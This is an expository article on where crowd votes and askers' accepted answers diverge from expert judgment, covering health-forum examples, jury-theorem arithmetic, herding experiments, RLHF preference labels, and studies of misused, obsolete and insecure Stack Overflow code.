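# Where crowd approval and expert judgment diverge in advice domains

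## How crowd approval and expert judgment are measured

Question-and-answer sites, health forums and legal help communities publish advice from the public and let readers vote on it. The votes largely determine which answers visitors see first. AI developers also use votes and similar ratings to train the language models behind chatbots. Both uses work well only to the extent that lay people approve of the advice a doctor, lawyer or engineer would judge correct, and the two groups can disagree.

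In an invented example, a man burns his hand on an oven door and asks a health forum what to do. A short, friendly reply tells him to hold ice on the burn until it stops hurting. He does, the pain fades, and he marks the reply as his accepted answer. It gets 127 upvotes. Another reply, which tells him to hold the hand under cool running water for twenty minutes and keep ice off it, gets 15. A burns nurse would choose the water, because ice can further damage burned skin while numbing the hand.

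### What votes and accepted answers record

Crowd approval means the votes, likes or ratings that lay readers other than the asker give an answer. Most sites summarize it as a vote score, which *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, defines as upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Overflow's help page *What should I do when someone answers my question?* recommends upvoting answers that are helpful and well-researched. Stack Internal, a related product for companies, recommends upvoting posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. Neither instruction mentions correctness. Voters may well take "helpful" to include it, but they don't have to check an answer before voting.

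Asker approval is the judgment of the person who asked, shown by an accepted-answer mark, a thumbs-up or a stated willingness to act on the advice. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means that the asker received an answer that "worked for them personally", and it is not a final verdict. Some askers never return to accept an answer, and those who do may leave the mark in place when a better answer arrives. Microsoft gives a similar warning about accepted answers on its own site. A thumbs-up in a private chat with a language model is also asker approval, because nobody else is reading the chat.

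*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps accepted answers separate from vote scores when assembling preference data. An accepted answer reflects the judgment of one person, the asker, while a vote score combines the votes of many readers. The asker knows the circumstances and has a reason to try the advice. Readers often lack both that knowledge and that reason, though some know far more about the subject.

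In September 2021, Stack Overflow stopped pinning the accepted answer, the one the asker chose, to the top of the page and began sorting strictly by score. Users disagreed about the change. One objected that people who don't have the problem upvote whatever looks convincing, while another thought the asker was the least qualified person to choose. Most sites in the network that reached a decision, including those for mathematics, physics and biology, asked for the same change, but Parenting, The Workplace and Interpersonal Skills wanted the asker's choice kept on top, perhaps because only the asker finds out whether the advice worked. In the discussion *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers*, one user counted 8,958 questions on the site for the typesetting system TeX, 4% of the total, where the accepted answer did not have the highest score. Others explained the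 mismatch by saying that askers accept the first thing that works, even if it works by chance, that impressive answers outscore relevant ones, and that an answer posted a few hours earlier has a head start.

*Best-Answer Prediction in Q&A Sites Using User Information* (2022) argues that the asker will not necessarily choose the correct answer, but that later votes could indicate its "absolute correctness". Whether they do needs to be tested, and the burn case shows that the asker and the crowd can both approve of bad advice. The man could feel whether the ice relieved his pain, but he had no way to test whether it damaged tissue. Economists would call the safety of the advice a credence quality, one that the buyer or reader cannot judge even after using the product or advice. Lay preference is the term for crowd approval and asker approval together when both go against the judgment of qualified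 people.

### Expert judgment and the standard behind it

Expert judgment is a rating of an answer's correctness or safety by people qualified in its field. Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020) used a fairly typical procedure in *You Get What You Pay for on Health Care Question and Answer*. They trained two physicians, hid from them which website each answer came from, and asked them to rate six qualities on a five-point scale: accuracy (agreement with the best evidence or with generally accepted medical practice), completeness, relevance, objectivity, readability and the credibility of the source. They then averaged the ratings into one index. That is reasonable for judging a website, but high readability can partly offset low accuracy, so a higher score does not always mean the experts thought an answer was more correct.

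The experts also need a standard to judge answers by, and the standards available depend on the field. A programming answer can be judged by running the code and checking its output. This test takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But it covers only the cases somebody thought to include, so code can pass and still contain a security hole. Most questions about medicine or law have no such test.

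A panel of experts can judge nearly any question, but panels are expensive and therefore small. Their members disagree, and people with the same training can share the same mistake. They also judge from a few paragraphs of text, without seeing the patient. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes accuracy against the true label, which nobody observes, from agreement with the combined labels of human judges. Researchers have often confused the two. Comparing advice with a panel's majority verdict measures only agreement.

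Researchers could instead judge advice by its outcome, such as whether a burned hand healed or a tenant kept the flat. Outcomes may be better evidence than opinions, but they don't show what would have happened with different advice. Most small burns heal whatever people put on them, and a sound legal argument can lose in court. The people who return to a forum to report what happened may also differ from those who don't.

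A published guideline is the natural standard for the burn. A medical body or regulator has already set it, so a researcher can check hundreds of answers against it without convening a panel for each. But guidelines go out of date, differ between countries and leave out unusual cases, and a good doctor sometimes departs from one for good reason. Committees of experts write them, so they can also contain the same mistakes a panel would make.

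### From votes to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. The process can start with votes.

The first product is a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same question was preferred. For *WorldPM* (2025), a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues took posts from public forums, randomly chose two replies to the same post with different vote scores, and labelled the higher-scoring reply as preferred. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset applies the same idea to Reddit comments. Other methods combine votes with the asker's own choice. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) scores a Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it, so acceptance adds about as much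 as doubling the votes. The ice reply would get 7 + 1 = 8 and the water reply 4.

Next comes the reward model, a model trained on preference labels to predict which answer people will prefer. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The usual formula for turning two such numbers into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

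If the reward model scores ice one point above water, it predicts that people will prefer ice with probability 0.73. If it scores ice one point below, the probability is 0.27. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Here the label favours ice, so the penalty is 0.31 in the first case and 1.31 in the second. In both cases, training raises the score for ice and lowers the score for water. Over millions of pairs, the model picks up whatever features tend to go with winning. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing.

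In the last stage, the language model writes several answers to a new question, and the reward model scores each one in place of the voters. In the version Wang and colleagues use, training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Before this stage, they also fine-tune the vote-trained reward model on other preference data, so forum votes need not be the only influence.

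No burns nurse is involved in this process unless a developer includes one. The label also omits the margin of the vote, so 127 votes against 15 produces the same record as 16 against 15 unless the developer filters or weights pairs by margin. The reward model then compresses everything that won the votes into one number. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things it has to compress. Lambert also says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with a poem. Advice fits that description poorly, because a question about a burn usually has a right answer but no easy way to check it.

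Testing the finished system on more votes would not reveal a gap between the votes and what matters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) makes the general point about paid raters that a model's success with the people who supplied its labels shows that it has fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what matters.

### Pairwise agreement and the agreement ceiling

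Pairs of answers are the natural unit for comparing votes with expert judgment because training also uses pairs. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which lay people and experts prefer the same answer. Guessing gives 50%. The upper limit on how well any other signal can match experts is harder to set because experts disagree among themselves. This limit, called the agreement ceiling, is how often experts agree with one another.

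Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and the crowd agrees with an expert on 68. The crowd has then covered

$$\frac{68 - 50}{80 - 50} = \frac{18}{30} = 60\%$$

of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. The raw figure of 68% would look poor beside 100%, and much better in a field where experts themselves manage only 70%.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, however. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses cases in which models outscore human raters where the raters often disagree. To see how this can happen, suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, that each expert finds it with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For this to equal 0.80, *p* must be about 0.89. A signal that was always right would therefore match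 an expert 89% of the time, well above the supposed limit of 80%. On the same assumptions, a crowd that matches an expert on 68% of pairs finds the better answer about 73% of the time. The 60% figure still holds and has a clearer meaning, as the crowd's edge over guessing (about 23 points) divided by a single expert's (about 39 points).

Raters' errors are rarely independent. Experts who learned the same mistaken rule will agree more often than they are right. Lay people and experts may both prefer longer answers, which raises their agreement without making either group more accurate.

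The ceiling also depends on which pairs are chosen. Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a pair of summaries that split annotators eleven to eleven with a pair on which they were unanimous. A researcher who drops pairs that divide annotators evenly or nearly so will report a higher ceiling and probably a higher crowd figure, so raw percentages from two studies are hard to compare.

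The ceiling on agreement also depends on how the researcher combines the experts. *UrbanAlign* (2026), a paper on judgments of city images, estimates the ceiling by splitting the raters at random into two groups, comparing the groups' majority choices and averaging over 100 splits. Majorities are usually steadier than individuals, so this gives a higher ceiling than comparing two single experts. The fair comparison for the crowd is then its agreement with a panel's majority.

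A hundred pairs is also a small sample. The sampling error on 68 out of 100 is about nine points either way, so even if the ceiling were known exactly, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 90%, rather than 60%. Unless the researcher weights disagreements by severity, the count also treats a preference for a slightly dated answer the same as a preference for a dangerous one.

### Average accuracy and sorting by votes

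Studies of online advice often merge the question of how accurate a site's answers are on average with the question of whether its votes rank better answers above worse ones. A site can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose 90% of the answers on one site are correct, but its votes are unrelated to correctness. On a second site, only half the answers are correct, but when a right and a wrong answer respond to the same question, the right one has the higher score 85% of the time. Someone who opens an answer at random is better off on the first site. A developer looking for preference labels would be better served by the second, because its votes help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

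When votes are used as a training target, only how well they sort the answers to each question matters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns from the difference between two answers to the same question, so a high standard across the whole site raises both and cancels out. Average accuracy matters for other purposes, such as training a model to imitate the answers. It also limits what sorting can achieve, because if every reply to a question is wrong, the best possible vote can only select the least bad one.

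Knowing that a site's top-voted answers were correct 85% of the time is not enough to show that the votes were useful, because the low-voted answers may have been correct just as often. If only 40% of the low-voted answers were correct, the votes did much to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Comparing vote scores across different questions is also misleading, because all the answers to a busy question tend to get more votes. A proper test of sorting needs at least two answers to the same question, the votes each received, and a rating of each by an expert who has not seen the votes.

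## When a lay majority can be expected to be right

The standard mathematical argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several readers each choose between two answers to a question, and only one answer is correct. The theorem assumes that one reader being right makes no other reader more or less likely to be right, and that every reader has the same probability of choosing the correct answer. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that if that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

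For an odd number of voters, *n*, the chance of a correct majority is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Take three voters with *p* = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, already a little better than one voter alone. Larger groups gain much more:

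| Voters | Majority correct if *p* = 0.6 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

On these assumptions, about 40 readers who are each right 60% of the time do as well as one professional who is right 90% of the time. But the same arithmetic makes a crowd less reliable when most of its members share a misconception. If 60% of readers believe that ice is the best treatment for a burn, a vote among 101 of them will almost certainly favour ice, so someone with a burn would do better to ask one reader at random.

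Real crowds answer many different questions, and *p* varies among them. Suppose it is 0.7 on 80% of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, where the evidence misleads most people. The average is 0.62, and applying the theorem to that average would predict that 101 voters get over 99% of the questions right. In fact they get nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so they score about 80%, and adding voters can't improve on that. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general version of this result, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. It requires *p* to be above 0.5 by a given amount more often than it is below 0.5 by the same amount. The crowd's advantage is an average across questions, so a large crowd can still get most of the dangerous questions wrong if they are among the misleading 20%.

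### What people can learn from following advice

Whether *p* is above one half depends largely on what voters have been able to find out. Economists classify goods in a similar way, by when buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before purchase, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which have qualities that a buyer often cannot judge even after use, like the safety of the burn advice.

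According to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), the term "credence good" now has two meanings. Some economists use it for goods where customers can see how well off they end up but don't know what they needed. Others use it for goods where customers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with organic food. Advice can have both problems, as it did for the man with the burn.

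Advice that works may still be bad. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs and the owner notices no difference, because the owner can observe only whether the problem still exists. "It worked for me" therefore rules out advice that leaves the problem in place, but not advice that is excessive or risky. With an illness that clears up by itself, it doesn't even rule out advice that does nothing.

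Their review also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Patients who can't judge whether they need an operation may be accepting unnecessary ones, although doctors' families may also be healthier. Most of this literature is about sellers who cheat. People who answer questions on forums usually have nothing to sell, but readers have just as much trouble detecting an honest mistake.

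A single answer usually has qualities of all three kinds. Any reader can judge whether it is clear and polite, and someone who tries it can judge whether it solves the immediate problem, but both may be unable to judge whether it is safe. The examples below are ordered roughly from advice users can check to advice they can't.

| Advice about | What the user notices | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
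| A spreadsheet formula | Whether the total is right, within seconds | An error in a case that hasn't come up yet |
| A wine stain | Whether it comes out, the same day | Very little |
| A cold | Recovery within a week or two | That the remedy made no difference |
| Ice on a burn | Less pain, within minutes | Further damage to the skin |
| Stopping a blood-pressure drug that causes dizziness | Less dizziness, within days | A higher risk of stroke for years |
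| A home-made will | A signed document, the same day | That the will is invalid, which the heirs discover |

Feedback can raise *p* because people who tried the advice come back to vote, and because other voters remember trying something similar. Without feedback, lay readers have to judge an answer by how it reads, so *p* should be near one half unless correct answers also tend to be more appealing. Misleading feedback is worse than none because it can push *p* below one half. For example, ice makes a burn feel better nearly every time, so a whole population can learn the wrong treatment from experience.

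The relevant *p* is also that of voters, who are a small minority of readers. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view, though its data don't measure this directly. Voters will judge better than readers as a whole if the people who know the subject are the ones who vote, but they may judge worse if people vote mainly when an answer confirms what they already thought.

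### Herding and the advantage of early answers

Voters can lack independence even if they don't influence one another. If they read the same article or learned the same home remedy as children, they'll tend to be right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these common causes and notes that a secret ballot doesn't remove them. Most question-and-answer sites don't have a secret ballot anyway, because they show people each answer's score before they vote on it.

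In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) used a randomised experiment to measure the effect of showing scores on a news site where users comment and vote. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received one artificial upvote on arrival, 1,942 received one artificial downvote, and 95,290 received neither. Because the assignment was random, differences in comment quality can't explain later differences between the groups.

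The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see one with no planted vote. Viewers were no more likely to downvote it, so its rating stayed inflated and ended 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and in the long run the two cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the planted votes drew more people into voting, but the team found little sign that they drew in a different kind of person. At least part of the effect came from users changing their opinion of the comment.

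A 25% increase would not reverse a vote of 127 to 15, but it could easily reverse a vote of 12 to 10, which would also flip the preference label. The experiment shows that votes influence later votes, but because nobody rated whether the comments were correct, it doesn't show how much accuracy a crowd loses as a result.

The asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes may depend on the site. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) planted random votes on Reddit in an experiment covering about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote made no significant difference to the average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%. The earlier site listed comments by date, whereas Reddit ranks them by votes and shows only the top 200 by default. A single downvote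 in a busy thread may therefore put a comment where few people will see it and correct its score. Answers to a question on Reddit are comments, so the 37% figure is more relevant to advice.

Copying can remove most of the benefit of a large crowd. In a model that the encyclopedia describes, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the first voter is the leader, the others copy half the time, and anyone judging alone is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), the majority among 11 voters is right about 62% of the time, compared with 75% without copying. Among 101 voters, the majority is right 60% of the time instead of 98%, so it does no better than the first voter alone.

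Early answers have an advantage even when readers vote independently. Suppose 100 people read the first answer and one in five upvotes it, while only 40 read a better answer posted that evening and two in five upvote that. The first answer wins by 20 votes to 16, although readers were twice as likely to upvote the second. If the site also sorts by score, the first answer stays on top and keeps getting more readers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset allows for this by including a pair of Reddit comments only when the later one has the higher score.

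Ordinary voting records don't show how much of an answer's early lead is luck, since a good answer will attract votes both early and late. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) addresses this problem on Stack Exchange by using how soon each answer arrived after the question. Arrival time affects an answer's early votes and its position on the page. The paper assumes that it affects later votes in no other way, and on that basis estimates the separate effects of early votes and position. Compared with these estimates, ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the influence of starting position by a factor of up to 1.9. So an answer's place on the page seems to matter more than simple correlations suggest, and its displayed score less. The assumption is open to doubt, because someone who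 answers late can read the earlier answers and improve on them, and the paper's adjustment for the answerer's reputation only partly deals with this.

A vote score may therefore be a poor guide even to what lay people think. Dev and colleagues cite a study that collected independent judgments on 400 pairs of Reddit images through an online game. The images' Reddit scores did not predict those judgments very well.

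### Predictions about feedback and harm

If voters learn mainly from feedback, votes should track correctness where bad advice fails quickly and visibly, but not where the harm is delayed, hidden, rare or borne by other people. Someone voting on pension advice this week can't know how it will turn out in thirty years. An invalid will hurts the heirs, who weren't in the thread, and a website owner who copies insecure login code may never hear from the users whose passwords leak.

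Even conscientious users can miss a rare harm. Suppose a remedy seriously injures one in 500 people who use it, and 50 people try it. The chance that none of them is injured is (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 90%. If none is injured, all 50 would truthfully recommend it. A doctor who has read a trial with 20,000 patients would know about the risk, which these users could not have learned about from one another.

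One way to test the feedback explanation is to compare visible and hidden faults on the same site. If voters punish code that crashes but overlook code that is insecure, that supports the explanation. If they punish both about equally, they must be drawing on training or another source of knowledge. Comparing fields would be less informative. Even if votes agree with experts more closely on programming than on medicine or law, relative to the agreement ceiling in each, the difference could come from the voters rather than the feedback. Many people who vote on programming answers are programmers, while most people on a health forum are presumably not doctors.

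The size of the winning margin offers another test. If voters are competent, a large margin should be a better sign of correctness than a small one. The margin should have little relation to correctness if voters have no useful feedback. If experience has misled them, a large margin should be a bad sign, because more votes make a wrong majority more likely. Researchers would need to compare answers posted at about the same time, or they could mistake the advantage of early answers for agreement among voters.

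The asker has usually tried the advice, so their acceptance of an answer should be better evidence than its vote score of whether a fix solves the problem. Acceptance should be no better than votes as evidence of safety when the harm is hidden, and could be worse if the harmful treatment brings immediate relief.

Herding ought to be strongest where readers can't judge an answer for themselves, but the 2013 experiment gives this only weak support. According to MIT News, planted upvotes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT, economics, general news or "fun". The IT result fits the prediction fairly well, but the economics result doesn't, unless the site's readers were unusually confident about the subject. The experiment also tested comments on news stories rather than advice.

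The feedback explanation would be seriously weakened if lay votes on drug interactions matched pharmacists' judgments as closely as votes on spreadsheet formulas matched the correct totals. It would also be weakened if voters often preferred formulas that plainly gave the wrong total.

### Deference to knowledgeable commenters

A crowd may do better than its members' own knowledge would suggest, because voters can see who wrote an answer and what other people said about it. If a burns nurse comments that ice can damage the skin, readers who didn't know this may change their votes. Voters can also use the score. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Social influence bias and the karma system* says that when a post's mathematics was too hard to follow, they upvoted it if the first three votes were all positive but not if they were all negative, since that probably meant an error in the maths.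 This herding is sensible if the first three voters checked the maths.

In the opinion-leader model, suppose lay voters are right only 40% of the time by themselves, but half the time they copy an expert who is right 90% of the time. Copying raises the majority's accuracy from 25% to about 86% with eleven voters, and from 2% to about 90% with 101. In a large enough crowd, the majority will follow the expert even if voters copy much less often. When the expert is right, a voter who copies with probability *c* is right with probability *c* + 0.4(1 − *c*), which exceeds one half once *c* exceeds one sixth. But copying can make the majority less accurate if the voters were already competent. With *p* = 0.6, copying the same expert half the time would reduce the accuracy of 101 voters from 98% to 90%.

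All this depends on readers picking the right person to follow. On Stack Exchange they seem to look at badges, which the site awards largely on the basis of earlier votes. Dev and colleagues found that gold badges increased the votes an answer received, and that this effect was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as ordinary regression indicated. The reputation score had only a small effect. To separate the effect of a badge from that of ability, the researchers used the popularity of the questions a person had answered in the past, which they argue is unrelated to that person's ability. If they are right, voters give extra credit to people who happened to answer popular questions. Where voters can't recognise a correct answer, a badge based on their votes mostly shows that they liked its holder's earlier answers.

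Reputation also had little effect in a laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues ran with 936 participants. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before barely changed the market's efficiency, whereas making sellers liable for inadequate treatment changed it substantially. The sellers could profit by cheating, so the result carries over only loosely to volunteers on a forum, though those volunteers rarely face liability either. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, propose deferring to experts explicitly by giving them more voting weight on subjects where misconceptions are common, such as vaccination.

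An experiment could settle whether informal deference helps. Researchers would show the same pairs of answers to three randomly chosen groups of lay readers. The first group would see only the text, the second would also see the comments, and the third would see the text and comments with names and badges. Experts who had not seen the votes would judge which answer was correct. If the second group did better than the first, readers were learning from what the comments said. Any further gain in the third group would come from knowing who was speaking. Researchers could then move a gold badge from the correct answer to the wrong one to see whether readers still followed it.

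On an existing site, researchers could compare the votes cast before and after a knowledgeable person points out a mistake. A shift towards the correct answer would be encouraging, provided that confident but mistaken comments didn't shift votes away from it to a similar degree. Studies in which lay people rate bare text can't test this, because they remove the names and comments that voters might have relied on. Even if lay people judged poorly on their own in such a study, the votes on a public site could still be better.

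## Votes on programming answers

Audits of the site's existing votes suggest that a high score is weak evidence that code won't fail under heavy use, stop working after an update or let an attacker in. Programming should be one of the easier fields for crowds to judge, because readers can run the code and many of them are programmers, but code that works today can still have these faults.

### Code that works

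Two studies cited in an early draft of *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?* found that most code snippets on Stack Overflow are fragments that a compiler would reject, which makes it harder to check votes against working code. A fragment can still be the right answer. *From Query to Usable Code* (2016) distinguishes between whether a snippet runs and whether it answers the question correctly and completely. One of its examples is an answer that fixes the faulty lines of the asker's program but does nothing without the rest of that program. A researcher who ran every snippet by itself would count this answer as a failure even though it fixes the bug.

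The asker's verdict is therefore the closest thing to a direct test, and readers mostly agree with it. *How Do Java Developers Reuse StackOverflow Answers in Their GitHub Projects?* (2023) cites a finding by Gantayat and colleagues that the accepted answer was also the top-voted one in 81% of threads. Some of that overlap probably comes from the layout, since Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page until 2021. The rest may be because askers and voters both noticed that the code worked, or because both liked the same clear explanation.

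### Misuse of other people's code

Most programs rely on other people's code, which they call through an application programming interface (API). APIs have rules, such as closing a file after writing to it. The early draft describes two answers about writing data to a file in Java, both accepted and upvoted. The first never closes the file. In a short program this does no harm, because the operating system cleans up when the program exits. In a server that runs for weeks, unclosed files can pile up until the system can't open any more, and some of the data may never reach the disk. The second answer closes the file but ignores errors that can occur during writing. Someone who tries either answer will probably see the right data in the file, so they have good reason to upvote it.

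In the published version of their study (2018), Tianyi Zhang, Ganesha Upadhyaya and three colleagues measured how often Stack Overflow posts contain potential misuses of Java methods. They searched 380,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to learn how programmers normally call 100 popular methods, confirmed 180 of the resulting patterns against online documentation, and compared 217,818 posts with them. Slides by Pereira (2018), *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, summarise the results. About 31% of the posts contained a potential misuse. The share was 29% among posts that the asker had accepted or other users had upvoted, and 34% among the rest.

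Misuse was therefore only five percentage points less common in approved posts, and even that gap may depend on the method. The early draft, which used 31,801 posts and a different set of GitHub projects, reported misuse in 51% of accepted or upvoted posts and 50% of the others. Among the accepted or upvoted posts, it found no strong correlation between misuse and vote score.

Two of the researchers inspected 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program if someone copied the code unchanged. If those 400 were typical, about 22% of all the posts contained a harmful misuse that the tool could detect.

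The standard in this study also started out as a kind of crowd opinion, because it came from what most programmers on GitHub do, and sometimes most of them are wrong. For example, a Java program that writes text with the PrintWriter class should close the writer in a block that runs even after an error. Only 17% of the GitHub code that closed a PrintWriter did it this way, and the correct pattern ranked fourteenth among those the software found. Because of cases like this, the researchers had to inspect the patterns by hand.

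Some misuses crash a program only on unusual input. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance* (2019), describes a browser extension that warns Stack Overflow readers about such cases. One warning concerns code that reads a named field from a data file and crashes if the field is missing. A voter whose file contains the field would never see the crash.

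### Outdated answers

Answers can also become wrong as software changes. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Haoxiang Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for comments that called an answer "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They found 52,177 answers with such comments, and a manual check of 669 suggested that about 75% were obsolete.

Of the obsolete answers the researchers found, 44.1% were accepted. This doesn't show that accepted answers are more likely to be obsolete, because more people may read them and notice the problem. But the researchers found no case in which the asker moved the accepted mark after someone pointed out the problem. In a sample of 669 answers confirmed to be obsolete, only 20.5% were updated.

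In 58.4% of cases, commenters pointed out that an answer was obsolete within 24 hours of its posting, so most of these answers were probably obsolete from the start. Askers were more likely than other commenters to report an error from running the code, presumably because they had tried it. Other commenters more often relied on knowing that a newer version existed.

Studies based on comments miss the answers that nobody complained about. The same researchers therefore checked answers that cite RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. They found 10,793 answers citing an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and the people who posted them had updated only 611 (5.7%). The early draft on API misuse cites a similar result from Zhou and colleagues, who found that 86 of 200 accepted answers used deprecated APIs and that only three of these problems had been acknowledged on the site.

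Outdated answers can still work for people with older software, as 63.8% of the obsolete answers in the confirmed sample did. A vote score doesn't show which users an answer still works for, and it counts an upvote from 2010 as much as one from today. In *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), one person who answers questions on Stack Overflow complained that old answers rank highly on Google, so people see them first, "then try and fail". Stack Overflow later proposed labelling outdated answers, but only nine answers had the label when *Skill over Scale* (2023) appeared.

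### Insecure code that removes the error

Security is a harder test for votes. It is largely a credence quality, and insecure code often does exactly what the asker wanted.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined Java answers posted on Stack Overflow between 2008 and 2017. They used question tags and a code-matching tool to find 25,855 snippets that seemed to call security functions. That was too many to read, so they kept the 8,690 that closely resembled at least one other snippet and labelled them by hand. They applied fixed rules, which for example prohibited the old DES cipher, RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits and code that accepts every certificate. They counted an answer as insecure if any of its snippets broke a rule. After they removed irrelevant code, 1,429 answers remained, of which 785 were secure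 and 644 (45%) were insecure.

Certificate errors show how an insecure answer can win approval. When a phone app connects to its server over SSL/TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. The app checks that it trusts the issuer and that the certificate matches the server's address. The check fails if, for example, the programmer created the certificate themselves for a test server. Java then reports an error and refuses to connect, and the programmer asks on Stack Overflow how to get rid of it.

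One common answer to certificate errors in Java replaces the checking code with empty methods, so the app accepts every certificate. Another line makes it accept every server name. The error message disappears and the app connects with its traffic still encrypted, but an attacker on the same café network can now present a self-signed certificate, pose as the server and read everything the app sends. A better answer would use a certificate from a recognised authority, or make the app trust only the real server's self-signed certificate. This takes more code, and the result looks the same to the programmer.

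Chen and colleagues found 32 near-copies of the insecure version, and askers had accepted 13 of them (41%). One answer warned against using the code in a real product, six others had at least one comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning. The largest group of secure answers was 65 near-copies about logging in to Facebook from an Android app, and askers accepted 18 of them (28%). Most of those 65 were relevant but didn't solve the asker's problem. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the result is what one would expect if askers reward what they can test.

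Stack Overflow's voting rules give little weight to users who know that an answer is insecure. At the time of the study *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017), a user needed 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, so a security specialist who had just joined could do neither. The paper points out that even an established user who writes a warning can downvote the answer only once. That vote counts the same as one from someone who was pleased to see the error go away. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2017 study found insecure snippets from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps.

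### Whether voters prefer insecure answers

The full results of the 2019 study don't support the conclusion that voters prefer insecure code, though the abstract can give that impression. It reports a mean score of 14 for insecure answers and 5 for secure ones, without a significance test.

Chen and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all 1,429 answers by score and tests whether one group tends to rank above the other, using only the order of the scores and not their size. The result was *p* = 0.97, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken as a sign of a real difference. With this many answers, the result implies that a randomly chosen insecure answer outscores a randomly chosen secure one almost exactly half the time, counting ties as half. The margin of error is about three percentage points, or somewhat more because many answers are near-copies.

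A few very popular posts must therefore be raising the averages. Ten insecure answers with 600 points each would add nine points to the mean of 644 answers. The insecure answers also came from threads with about twice as many views on average, and they were slightly older, which gave them more time to collect votes.

The results by type of code look much the same:

| Type of code | Share insecure | Mean score, insecure | Mean score, secure | *p* (rank test) |
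|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL/TLS connections | 70% | 18 | 7 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 7 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 8 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Hashing, e.g. of passwords | 29% | 14 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 21 | 1 | 0.04 |
| All | 45% | 14 | 5 | 0.97 |

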